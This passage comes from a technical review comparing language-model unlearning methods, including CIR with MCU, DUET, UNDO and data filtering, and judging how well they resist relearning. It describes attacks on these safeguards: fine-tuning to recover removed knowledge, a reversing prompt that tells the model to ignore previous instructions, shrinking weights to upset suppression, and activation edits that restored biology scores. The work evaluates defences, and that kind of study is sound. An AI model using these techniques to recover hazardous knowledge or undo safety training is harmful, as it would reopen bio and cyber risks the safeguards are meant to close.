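| MLP Breaking + MCU | 52.0 | 57.5 | 49.5 |
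| MLP Breaking + CIR | 37.2 | 29.7 | 39.4 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + SAM | 28.5 | 31.4 | 36.9 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 31.6 | 26.4 | 30.9 |

Most of the reduction came from CIR, which lowered the cybersecurity score by 18.6 points. Adding MCU lowered it by another 5.6 points. Without CIR, MCU lowered the three scores by only 1.3 to 3.8 points.

When added to CIR, SAM did slightly better than MCU on cybersecurity and worse on the other two sets. These gaps are hard to interpret because the tests are small. The cybersecurity set has 203 questions and the biology set has 144, which leaves about 41 and 29 for the final test, so a single question can change the score by 2.4 or 3.5 points. Xiao and colleagues also report results for SAM with MLP Breaking but without CIR. In these results, the figures for cybersecurity and years are identical in all five columns, so one set was probably copied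 by mistake.

Other checks support the explanation behind MCU. When the researchers removed 32 random directions instead of the dominant ones, cybersecurity accuracy after the attack was 37.6%, no better than with CIR alone. They also compared models that had forgotten equally well before the attack, because a model that starts from a lower score can look more or less robust than it is. Among these models, MCU still lowered the score after the attack from 38.9% to 32.6% on cybersecurity and from 29.6% to 25.4% on biology.

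On two other models, MCU lowered the cybersecurity score after the attack, from 30.3% to 24.3% for Gemma 2 (9 billion weights) and from 41.7% to 36.4% for Qwen3 (8 billion weights). Qwen3's score is still well above guessing, so the protection varies between models.

Xiao and colleagues also tried an attack aimed at their own method, which fine-tunes the unlearned model to match the original model's internal activations. Accuracy rose only from 25.8% to 28.7% on cybersecurity and from 23.9% to 28.0% on biology. They describe this as a stricter test than ordinary relearning, but on cybersecurity it recovered less than ordinary relearning did. The attack is also not a realistic threat, because it requires the original model, which an attacker could simply use instead.

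The method looks very efficient for removing a list of known facts. In the comparison of models matched for how much they had forgotten, the cybersecurity version needed only 208 training steps. In the main experiment, it scored 64.7% on a test of general knowledge, against 65.1% for the original model. But the forget set consisted of three short sentences for each question, so the developer had in effect written down every fact to be removed, which would be much harder to do for dangerous virology as a whole.

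It is also unclear whether MCU and CIR would work on a skill, because all three of Xiao and colleagues' test sets consist of factual questions. The argument for minor components is that they hold details specific to one example, such as the year of an event. But thousands of examples share Korean grammar or the rules of multiplication. An attacker's Korean text would push the model consistently towards that grammar, and the pushes wouldn't cancel.

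### Distilling into undamaged weights

UNDIAL distills a model into itself instead of into a fresh or damaged student. It takes the original model's outputs, lowers the logit of the token the model should forget, and trains the same model to match the result. If the model gives the tokens 42, 36 and 48 probabilities of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, lowering the logit for 42 by 5 changes the target probabilities to about 0.03, 0.73 and 0.24. Unlike gradient ascent, this gives training a definite stopping point.

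Zhong, Yang and Zhu (2026), in *DUET*, get the target from a prompt. Their teacher is the original model with an instruction in front of each question, such as one telling it to answer as if it had never heard of Harry Potter. The student is the same model without the instruction, and training makes it respond as if the instruction were there. In symbols, it minimises

$$\sum_{k \in C_K} \ell\big(z^{\text{student}}_k(x),\ z^{\text{teacher}}_k(\text{instruction} + x)\big),$$

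where $x$ is the question, $C_K$ is the set of $K$ tokens with the highest teacher logits, and $\ell$ is the Huber loss, which penalises large differences less severely than squared error does. They set $K$ to 1,000. The same loss on unrelated questions keeps the student's other answers in place, because the instruction shouldn't change those.

DUET needs very little data. For Harry Potter, the forget set was 100 questions without answers, totaling 1,319 tokens, and the retain questions added another 914 tokens. On 500 test questions, a Llama 3.2 model with 3 billion weights saw its score for overlap with the correct answers fall from 39.99 to 5.98, while its general knowledge score barely changed.

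The forgetting also carried over to a different kind of task. When Zhong and colleagues asked the model to continue passages about Harry Potter instead of answering questions, its score fell from 26.48 to 7.14. Its score for continuing unrelated passages also fell, from 65.75 to 55.26. Training on statements instead of questions largely fixed the drop on unrelated passages, where the score was 67.19, and the Harry Potter score was lower still, at 1.58.

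They then added a prompt telling each model to ignore any previous instructions. The table shows the overlap score on the 500 questions. A lower score means the model recovered less.

| Model | Without reversing prompt | With reversing prompt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 39.99 | 40.59 |
| Prompted teacher | 4.52 | 37.62 |
| DUET student | 5.98 | 7.27 |

The result shows that the student no longer depends on the instruction, which is useful for a company that keeps its weights private. But it is a very mild test of removal, because the student has no earlier instruction to ignore and the prompt could therefore have little effect.

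Zhong and colleagues also ran jailbreak tests, but their main experiments don't include a fine-tuning attack. DUET would probably do badly in one. In Lee and colleagues' oracle matching experiment, a student that started from the intact reference model relearned quickly even though its teacher had never learned the capability. DUET's student also starts from intact weights, and its teacher still contains the Harry Potter knowledge but doesn't output it.

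Erasing via language modelling (ELM) also trains a model to match the outputs of a version prompted with text such as "As a novice in bioweapons". Fan and colleagues found that ELM had almost no resistance to jailbreaks, and that refusal-based methods, including ELM, generally resisted relearning less well than GradDiff and NPO.

### The comparison on Korean and arithmetic

Lee and colleagues compared UNDO with six other methods in their language and arithmetic settings: the ordinary unlearning methods GradDiff, MaxEnt and RMU, plus SAM, RepNoise and UNDIAL. They measured each model's retained and forgotten abilities before any attack, after 40 steps of relearning and after 500. In the language setting, 40 steps is at most about 650,000 tokens of Korean, or less than 0.1% of what the reference model was trained on.

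The setup was fair in several ways. SAM and RepNoise started from the best MaxEnt settings, and UNDO used a MaxEnt teacher, so all three built on the same kind of suppression. Lee and colleagues tried eight values of $\rho$ for SAM, from 0.001 to 0.1, and eight combinations of the two RepNoise weights. They tried twelve learning rates for UNDIAL and the ordinary methods. They fixed UNDO at $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.1$ and varied how much retained performance it had to recover, which gave eight models with different trade-offs.

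Before the attack, UNDO had no clear advantage over the best of the methods that need less compute. GradDiff and MaxEnt suppressed the unwanted capability well and kept most of the model's other abilities, but they deteriorated quickly under relearning. SAM and RepNoise also lost much of their protection as the attack grew longer. UNDO kept the best balance between retained ability and resistance at both 40 and 500 steps, and came closest to the model trained on filtered data. Lee and colleagues plot these results without giving exact figures, so the size of UNDO's lead is hard to state.

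This is the best evidence that damage followed by distillation adds something that robust fine-tuning doesn't. It also fits what Xiao and colleagues found when they attacked SAM-trained models for longer than Fan and colleagues had.

However, the methods didn't get equal compute. Even on the lowest reading of Lee and colleagues' figures, UNDO's student in the language setting was trained on over a hundred times as much text as MaxEnt used. The comparison shows that a developer gets more resistance by using the extra compute for UNDO, but not that SAM or RepNoise would fail with the same compute. A smaller problem is that Lee and colleagues chose the learning rates for UNDIAL and the ordinary methods that gave the best trade-off between retaining and forgetting, which may not give the most resistance to relearning.

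More importantly, the comparison leaves out CIR and MCU, the strongest of the low-compute methods on factual questions. Running them on the Korean model should take very little compute, since the model has only 100 million weights and unlearning takes a few hundred steps. If they still resisted relearning after 500 steps, the case for UNDO would be much weaker. If they didn't, that would suggest they remove facts but not skills.

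The two approaches might also work together, though nobody seems to have tried combining them. A student with random weights receives only the teacher's outputs, so it gains nothing from a teacher that is hard to retrain, but an UNDO student inherits part of the teacher's weights. If CIR and MCU had already made the teacher resistant to relearning, a smaller $\alpha$ might be enough, and the repair would then take less text.

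### Removal during pretraining

Before training a model, a developer can try to keep the capability out, most simply by filtering the corpus. Lee and colleagues' oracle corresponds to filtering under ideal conditions. *Deep Ignorance* tested filtering on real pretraining runs, and its filtered models resisted much longer fine-tuning than models given safeguards afterwards. Glarou and Jaggi made a filtered model even more resistant by periodically adjusting its weights.

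Filtering adds little compute to pretraining, but the model still learns from every unwanted document the classifier misses. Gradient routing, which Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2024, is meant to make such mistakes less harmful. It keeps the unwanted documents in the corpus but reserves a small part of the network for them. When the model trains on a document labelled as unwanted, a mask blocks the gradients to the other weights, so only the reserved part learns from it. After training, the developer deletes that part. Boglioni and colleagues used a similar method to place personal details in known weights.

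The mask also offers some protection against labelling errors. Suppose a document about a dangerous virus reaches the model without a label, so all the weights can learn from it. If the reserved part has already learned the subject, the model may give the correct next word a probability of 0.9. The gradient on that word's logit is then −0.1. In a model that had never seen the subject and gave the word a probability of 0.01, the gradient would be −0.99. The rest of the network therefore receives a much weaker training signal from the document. This works only if the reserved part learns quickly and is active on unlabelled documents too.

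Selective gradient masking, a 2025 successor, develops the same idea with a focus on mislabelled data. Both methods need control of the whole pretraining run, so neither can be used on an existing model. They also have the same problem as targeted noise, because deleting the reserved weights removes only what training confined to them. If ordinary biology and dangerous virology use the same concepts, much of what an attacker needs may have developed in the rest of the network.

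### Choosing a method

The right choice depends mostly on when the developer starts and what must be removed. A developer planning a new model should probably filter its training data. For removing a definite list of facts from a finished model, CIR with MCU is the obvious first thing to try. UNDO and full distillation make more sense for removing a broad skill, or when the weights will be public and the budget is large.

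The attacks in the last column of the table differ in length, data and target, so they don't give a ranking.

| Method | Compute | Labels needed | Access needed | Strongest attack survived |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SAM | Up to about twice that of ordinary unlearning | Small forget and retain sets | Weights | 100 steps at one learning rate, in part |
| RepNoise | Far less than UNDO | Small forget and retain sets | Weights | Some fine-tuning, but not a wide sweep of learning rates |
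| CIR with MCU | A few hundred steps | Sentences stating the facts to forget, and a retain set | Weights | 100 passes over four-fifths of the facts, tested on the rest |
| UNDIAL | Far less than UNDO | Small forget set | Weights | Less resistant than UNDO after 40 and 500 steps |
| DUET | A few thousand tokens of questions | 100–200 forget questions without answers, and 100 retain questions | Weights | A reversing prompt |
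| UNDO, $\alpha = 0.6$ | 20–35% of the corpus | Small forget and retain sets | Weights and pretraining text | 500 steps at the best of ten learning rates, in part |
| Unlearn-and-Distill | As many steps as pretraining | Small forget and retain sets | Weights and pretraining text | The same 500-step attack, sometimes almost as well as the oracle |
| Data filtering | A full pretraining run and a classifier | The whole corpus, usually by classifier | Control of pretraining | The same 500-step attack, as the standard of comparison |

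## Trying it on a real model and hazardous knowledge

Lee and colleagues also tested UNDO on a model they had not trained, Google's Gemma-2-2B, and on knowledge that a developer might actually want to remove. They could do only a tiny fraction as much training as the model had originally received, and they had no oracle to compare with. The results were weaker than for Korean and arithmetic, and harder to interpret.

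### What the two scores measure

WMDP is a multiple-choice test that measures the unwanted knowledge. For *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), Li, Pan and colleagues recruited academics and technical consultants, who worked out how an attacker might use a language model and wrote questions about what that attacker would need to know. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question, and the dataset cost over $200,000 to develop. The preprint describes 4,157 questions, but the published version has 3,668. Of these, 1,273 are about biology, 1,987 about cybersecurity and 408 about chemistry, according to *ICCU* (2026).

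Publishing the most dangerous questions would help attackers, so WMDP's questions cover closely related knowledge instead. For example, a question may cover only one component of a cyberweapon. Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker. A high score is less informative, because the model may know the separate facts but be unable to combine them into a working plan.

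They tested this proxy on 122 biology questions that they had withheld as too sensitive. Two models scored about as well on these as on the public biology questions, both before and after unlearning. This supports the proxy reasonably well, although a score on 122 questions has a standard error of about 4 points.

MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) measures the retained knowledge with roughly 14,000 questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) describes it as a sanity check on general usefulness. Guessing scores 25% on both benchmarks.

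MMLU averages scores over 57 subjects, so it can hide serious damage in subjects close to what was unlearned. When Li and colleagues unlearned biology and cybersecurity in Zephyr-7B, an open-weight model with 7 billion weights, its MMLU score fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%, but its scores on two of those subjects, virology and computer security, fell sharply. If every subject counted equally, a model could drop from 50% to guessing on both and lose less than one point overall.

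### Making and repairing the student

Teachers trained with the original WMDP texts had met their training objective but still answered the test questions. Lee and colleagues therefore had Gemini Flash, a Google model, turn the texts into questions and answers. One question was how randomising a program's memory addresses makes it harder to inject malicious code. The forget set was questions from the hazardous texts. The retain set was half questions from harmless texts in the same field and half Wikitext.

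Li and colleagues, by contrast, used only Wikitext as retain text. They had also collected harmless biology and computing texts, but their method worked better without them, because retain texts too close to the target could teach the model the removed knowledge again. They also blamed Wikitext for the damage to virology and computer security, since it gave the method little information about which related knowledge to keep.

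Lee and colleagues made a MaxEnt teacher and an RMU teacher for each of the two fields. For MaxEnt, they changed the retain term to keep the model's probabilities close to the original model's instead of training on the text itself. They then applied UNDO with $\alpha = 0.25$ and $\beta = 0$, which shrinks every weight to 75% of its value and adds no noise.

They didn't have Google's pretraining corpus, so they repaired the students on a substitute:

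| Text | Share | Tokens out of 300 million |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Educational web pages | 35% | 105 million |
| Wikipedia | 35% | 105 million |
| Instructions and replies generated by language models | 29% | 87 million |
| Questions and answers from Wikipedia | 1% | 3 million |

This is 0.015% of the 2 trillion tokens that Google used.

The substitute probably contained very little expert virology or hacking, so distillation may not have restored any suppression that the shrinking had weakened. The students in the language setting got far more relevant training, because half their distillation text was Korean.

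It is also hard to tell how much the suppressed teacher contributed, because shrinking the weights and then training on mostly harmless text might slow relearning by itself. A control could shrink the original Gemma by the same amount and repair it on the same text, with the unsuppressed model as the teacher. If attacks then brought both students to the same WMDP score, the suppression would have added little. Lee and colleagues don't report this control.

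### The attacks

The attacks on Gemma were more varied than those on the small models. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned on the original documents or on the generated questions, always mixed with harmless text, and varied the passage length and the learning rate. In some attacks, they first shrank all the weights by 5%.

This light shrinking is a milder version of the damage UNDO applies. It may help an attacker because suppression can depend on a delicate balance between weights that supply an answer and weights that block it. RepNoise was much more vulnerable to this attack than to the others. The attack may work less well on UNDO's students because UNDO had already shrunk their weights more and then repaired them.

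The paper's text gives seven attack configurations in one place and six in another, while its table lists eight. One of the eight has "bio" in its name, so perhaps there were eight for biology and seven for cybersecurity. The discrepancy matters little, because the reported results use the strongest attack on each method.

Lee and colleagues ran every attack configuration on UNDO, then ran the most promising ones on all seeds of every method. This was fair to the rival methods because it avoided choosing attacks that work well only on them.

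Without a filtered Gemma for comparison, nobody can tell how much of what the attacks brought out was newly learned. *SHRED* (2026), which proposes another unlearning method, includes such a baseline in its TOFU experiments, a model that never saw the facts about the fictitious authors. Fine-tuning on 40 of the forgotten examples raised that model's average probability for the correct answers by only 0.05, compared with 0.67 for an RMU model. Nearly all of the RMU model's gain must therefore have been recovery.

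### The results

UNDO slowed relearning for both teachers in both fields, on average over four seeds. Like the earlier comparisons, these results appear only as curves, so the size of the effect is hard to judge.

The students also lost general knowledge. Lee and colleagues describe UNDO's MMLU score as "4.88% lower" on average, without saying whether they mean percentage points. The original Gemma scored 0.55, so a relative fall of 4.88% would leave about 0.52. Their table lists 0.49 for a repaired student at $\alpha = 0.25$, which fits a fall in percentage points much better. That loss is still slightly larger than 4.88 points, perhaps because of rounding or because the average compares the students with a different baseline.

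A loss of 5 points is too large to be noise. The researchers used 40% of MMLU, or about 5,600 questions, which gives a standard error of less than one point. The loss is also considerable for a model that starts only 30 points above guessing.

Other methods can do more damage than this, but not all do. When Xiao and colleagues used RMU on Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, its MMLU score fell from 65.1% to 52.8% after they removed cybersecurity knowledge and to 45.5% after they removed biology knowledge. Their best combination, MLP Breaking with CIR and MCU, barely lowered the score when it removed cybersecurity knowledge. The comparison with Gemma is only rough because the models and forget sets differ.

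UNDO clearly beat SAM and RepNoise on Korean and arithmetic, but not on WMDP. Lee and colleagues report that it is on the Pareto frontier for biology and competitive for cybersecurity, but acknowledge that its overall trade-off was similar to that of other methods. A method can be on the frontier while keeping less general knowledge than a rival if it resists relearning better.

This result is disappointing given UNDO's advantages. Its student was trained on more than 300 times as much text as the suppression step that produced its teacher. The rival methods were also tuned less than before, with only one configuration each of SAM and RepNoise, added to the two best MaxEnt settings. More tuning could have put them ahead.

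The drop in MMLU score makes even the slower relearning harder to interpret. A model that has forgotten some general biology will probably answer fewer WMDP questions correctly, however long the attack lasts, so part of UNDO's apparent resistance could come from damage to the model's general knowledge.

### Why heavier damage didn't work

The researchers used $\alpha = 0.6$ for the small models in the comparison with other methods. They tried the same value on Gemma, but the student never recovered. The last column of this table shows how much each student kept of the original model's advantage over guessing.

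| $\alpha$ | Weights after shrinking | MMLU after distillation | Advantage over guessing kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (original model) | 100% | 0.55 | 100% |
| 0.25 | 75% | 0.49 | 80% |
| 0.35 | 65% | 0.37 | 40% |
| 0.6 | 40% | 0.25 | 0% |

Between $\alpha = 0.25$ and $\alpha = 0.35$, the student lost another 12 points. This explains the choice of 0.25, the only one of the three values that left a reasonably useful model. Gemma was therefore damaged much less than the small models on which UNDO got its best results. An $\alpha$ of 0.25 would have made no meaningful difference to relearning in arithmetic.

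The student that scored 0.25 wasn't necessarily useless, since it might have relearned to write fluent English without recovering enough facts to beat guessing. Its loss on ordinary text or an MMLU score from before the repair would have shown whether this happened, but Lee and colleagues report neither.

They suspect that the students needed more training, because the small models needed a far larger share of their pretraining corpus to recover. They add that Google's corpus may cover more of what MMLU tests than their substitute did. They expect that a company with its own corpus and far more compute would not have these problems.

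This explanation is plausible, but the share of the corpus may be the wrong measure. The next table also gives the number of repair tokens per weight. Korean has a range because it is unclear what its 35% refers to.

| Setting | Weights | Repair tokens | Share of pretraining corpus | Repair tokens per weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arithmetic, $\alpha = 0.6$ | 300 million | 20 million | 20% | 0.07 |
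| Korean, $\alpha = 0.6$ | 100 million | 210–700 million | 35% | 2–7 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2 billion | 300 million | 0.015% | 0.15 |

Gemma got about twice as many repair tokens per weight as the arithmetic model, which recovered. That doesn't refute the explanation, because addition up to 50 is a tiny skill compared with 57 academic subjects. English is a fairer comparison, and against it Gemma got 14 to 47 times fewer repair tokens per weight.

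If the number of tokens per weight matters, Gemma would need roughly 4 to 14 billion tokens at $\alpha = 0.6$. At the speed of the original run, that would take between 100 and 330 hours on one GPU, which a university group could afford. If the share of the corpus matters instead, Gemma would need 35% of it, which is 700 billion tokens and would take about 16,000 GPU-hours.

The second possibility would support the researchers' explanation, that there was too little data, but it would also mean that the method scales poorly. Developers now train small models on far more text than they used to, and if the repair always takes a third of the corpus, it needs more data as the corpus grows.

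Scale is a concern for other reasons too. Google trained Gemma-2-2B on far more text per weight than Lee and colleagues used for the small models. Gemma may therefore store much more detail in each weight, and shrinking could spoil some that only a very long run would restore. It also has 26 layers instead of 14, and each layer passes its distortions on to the next.

Nvidia's quick repair of its pruned models is more encouraging, but its researchers had removed the least important units, whereas UNDO shrinks everything.

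The following experiment would help to separate these explanations:

1. Choose a model with a public pretraining corpus, such as OLMo, suppress a capability and make two copies with $\alpha = 0.6$.
2. Repair one copy on the original corpus and the other on a substitute like the one used for Gemma.
3. Measure both copies' MMLU scores and their loss on ordinary text after 300 million, 3 billion and 30 billion tokens.
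4. Repeat this with models of several sizes, and with models of the same size trained on different amounts of text.

If both copies recovered steadily, the Gemma students probably just needed a longer run. If only the copy repaired on the original corpus recovered, the problem would be the substitute text. The method itself would look doubtful if both copies stopped improving well below their teacher's performance. The last step would show whether the amount of repair needed grows with the number of weights or with the length of pretraining.

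The researchers would then need to attack students that had recovered the same MMLU score, because a full repair might also restore some of the hazardous knowledge. They could use the models from *Deep Ignorance* to compare a student made from an unfiltered model with a filtered model, which is the closest thing to an oracle for hazardous biology.

### How much a WMDP score can show

Even a perfect repair would leave doubts about the benchmark, because WMDP's texts and questions don't match well. *SHRED* searched the forget texts for keywords from the correct answers and found at least one for 92.9% of the biology questions but only 46.1% of the cybersecurity questions.

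Many of the cybersecurity matches were coincidences. The researchers looked at five and judged that only one document contained anything useful for answering the question. In another case, "special" in an answer about passwords had matched "specially" in a passage about graphics memory. They concluded that the texts contain useful information for only about 10–15% of the cybersecurity questions.

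That estimate is very rough, because one useful match in five is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 70%. The search also ignored words of fewer than seven letters, so it would miss a relevant document if the answer contained only short words. The researchers also had a reason to look for faults in the benchmark, since their method lowered cybersecurity scores by only 3 to 5 points.

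Still, their examples are persuasive. One question gives a short C program and asks what it prints. No document in the forget set could contain the answer, because the model has to follow the program step by step. A developer would presumably want to keep that skill, but a model that lost it would get a better WMDP score.

This may help explain RMU's good record on the benchmark. *SHRED* argues that RMU achieves large reductions by disrupting reasoning about the whole field, including questions the forget texts never covered. One member of Lee's team suspects that RMU looks better than simpler methods on WMDP because the datasets are messy and don't isolate the capability well. If so, an RMU teacher could pass this broader damage on to its student.

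The poor match does help with relearning tests. If the cybersecurity texts contain few of the answers, fine-tuning on them can't teach the model many, so a large recovery must come mostly from knowledge still in the weights. This makes the attack more like Deeb and Roger's test on held-out facts. The biology texts seem to cover more of the questions, so new learning could account for more of the recovery there.

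Cybersecurity scores, however, can fall less than biology scores before they reach the level of guessing. Before unlearning, Zephyr-7B scored 42.9% on cybersecurity and 65.5% on biology, and Yi-34B, a model with 34 billion weights, scored 45.8% and 76.3%. Both cybersecurity scores are only about 20 points above guessing, so a difference of two or three points between unlearning methods is a larger part of the possible range than it is in biology. A smaller model like Gemma-2-2B may start even closer to guessing.

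Multiple-choice scoring is another problem because it usually takes whichever of the letters A, B, C and D has the highest logit, so it records an answer even when the model would write nonsense if it generated text freely. Apparently thorough tests of robustness can also mislead. Li and colleagues' first evidence of robustness, reported in 2024, was that simple classifiers trained on the unlearned models' activations could barely beat guessing, and that an automated search for jailbreaks failed after 2,500 steps, although the search covered only one question from each field. But Łucki and colleagues later recovered almost all of an unlearned model's biology score by editing its activations.

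Shankar and colleagues conclude that WMDP and similar benchmarks measure suppression well but can't certify removal under attack. They also count hazardous knowledge among the threats that only true forgetting can adequately defend against. On that view, slower relearning on WMDP is an improvement but doesn't yet provide adequate protection.

Another limitation is that the models tested, including Gemma-2-2B, pose little danger. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) still tests WMDP unlearning on Phi-1.5B and Zephyr-7B, both released in 2023, and *SHRED* also uses Zephyr. A much more capable model might work out some of the missing facts from related knowledge, and we can't tell whether it would from a small model's benchmark score.

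No one seems to have published a trial of unlearning before distillation on a larger model. In the abstract of the NeurIPS version, Lee and colleagues correctly cite WMDP as evidence that UNDO makes unlearning more robust, but they have not tested Unlearn-and-Distill, their strongest method, on hazardous knowledge. They list this as future work, along with testing a full range of $\alpha$ values on WMDP.
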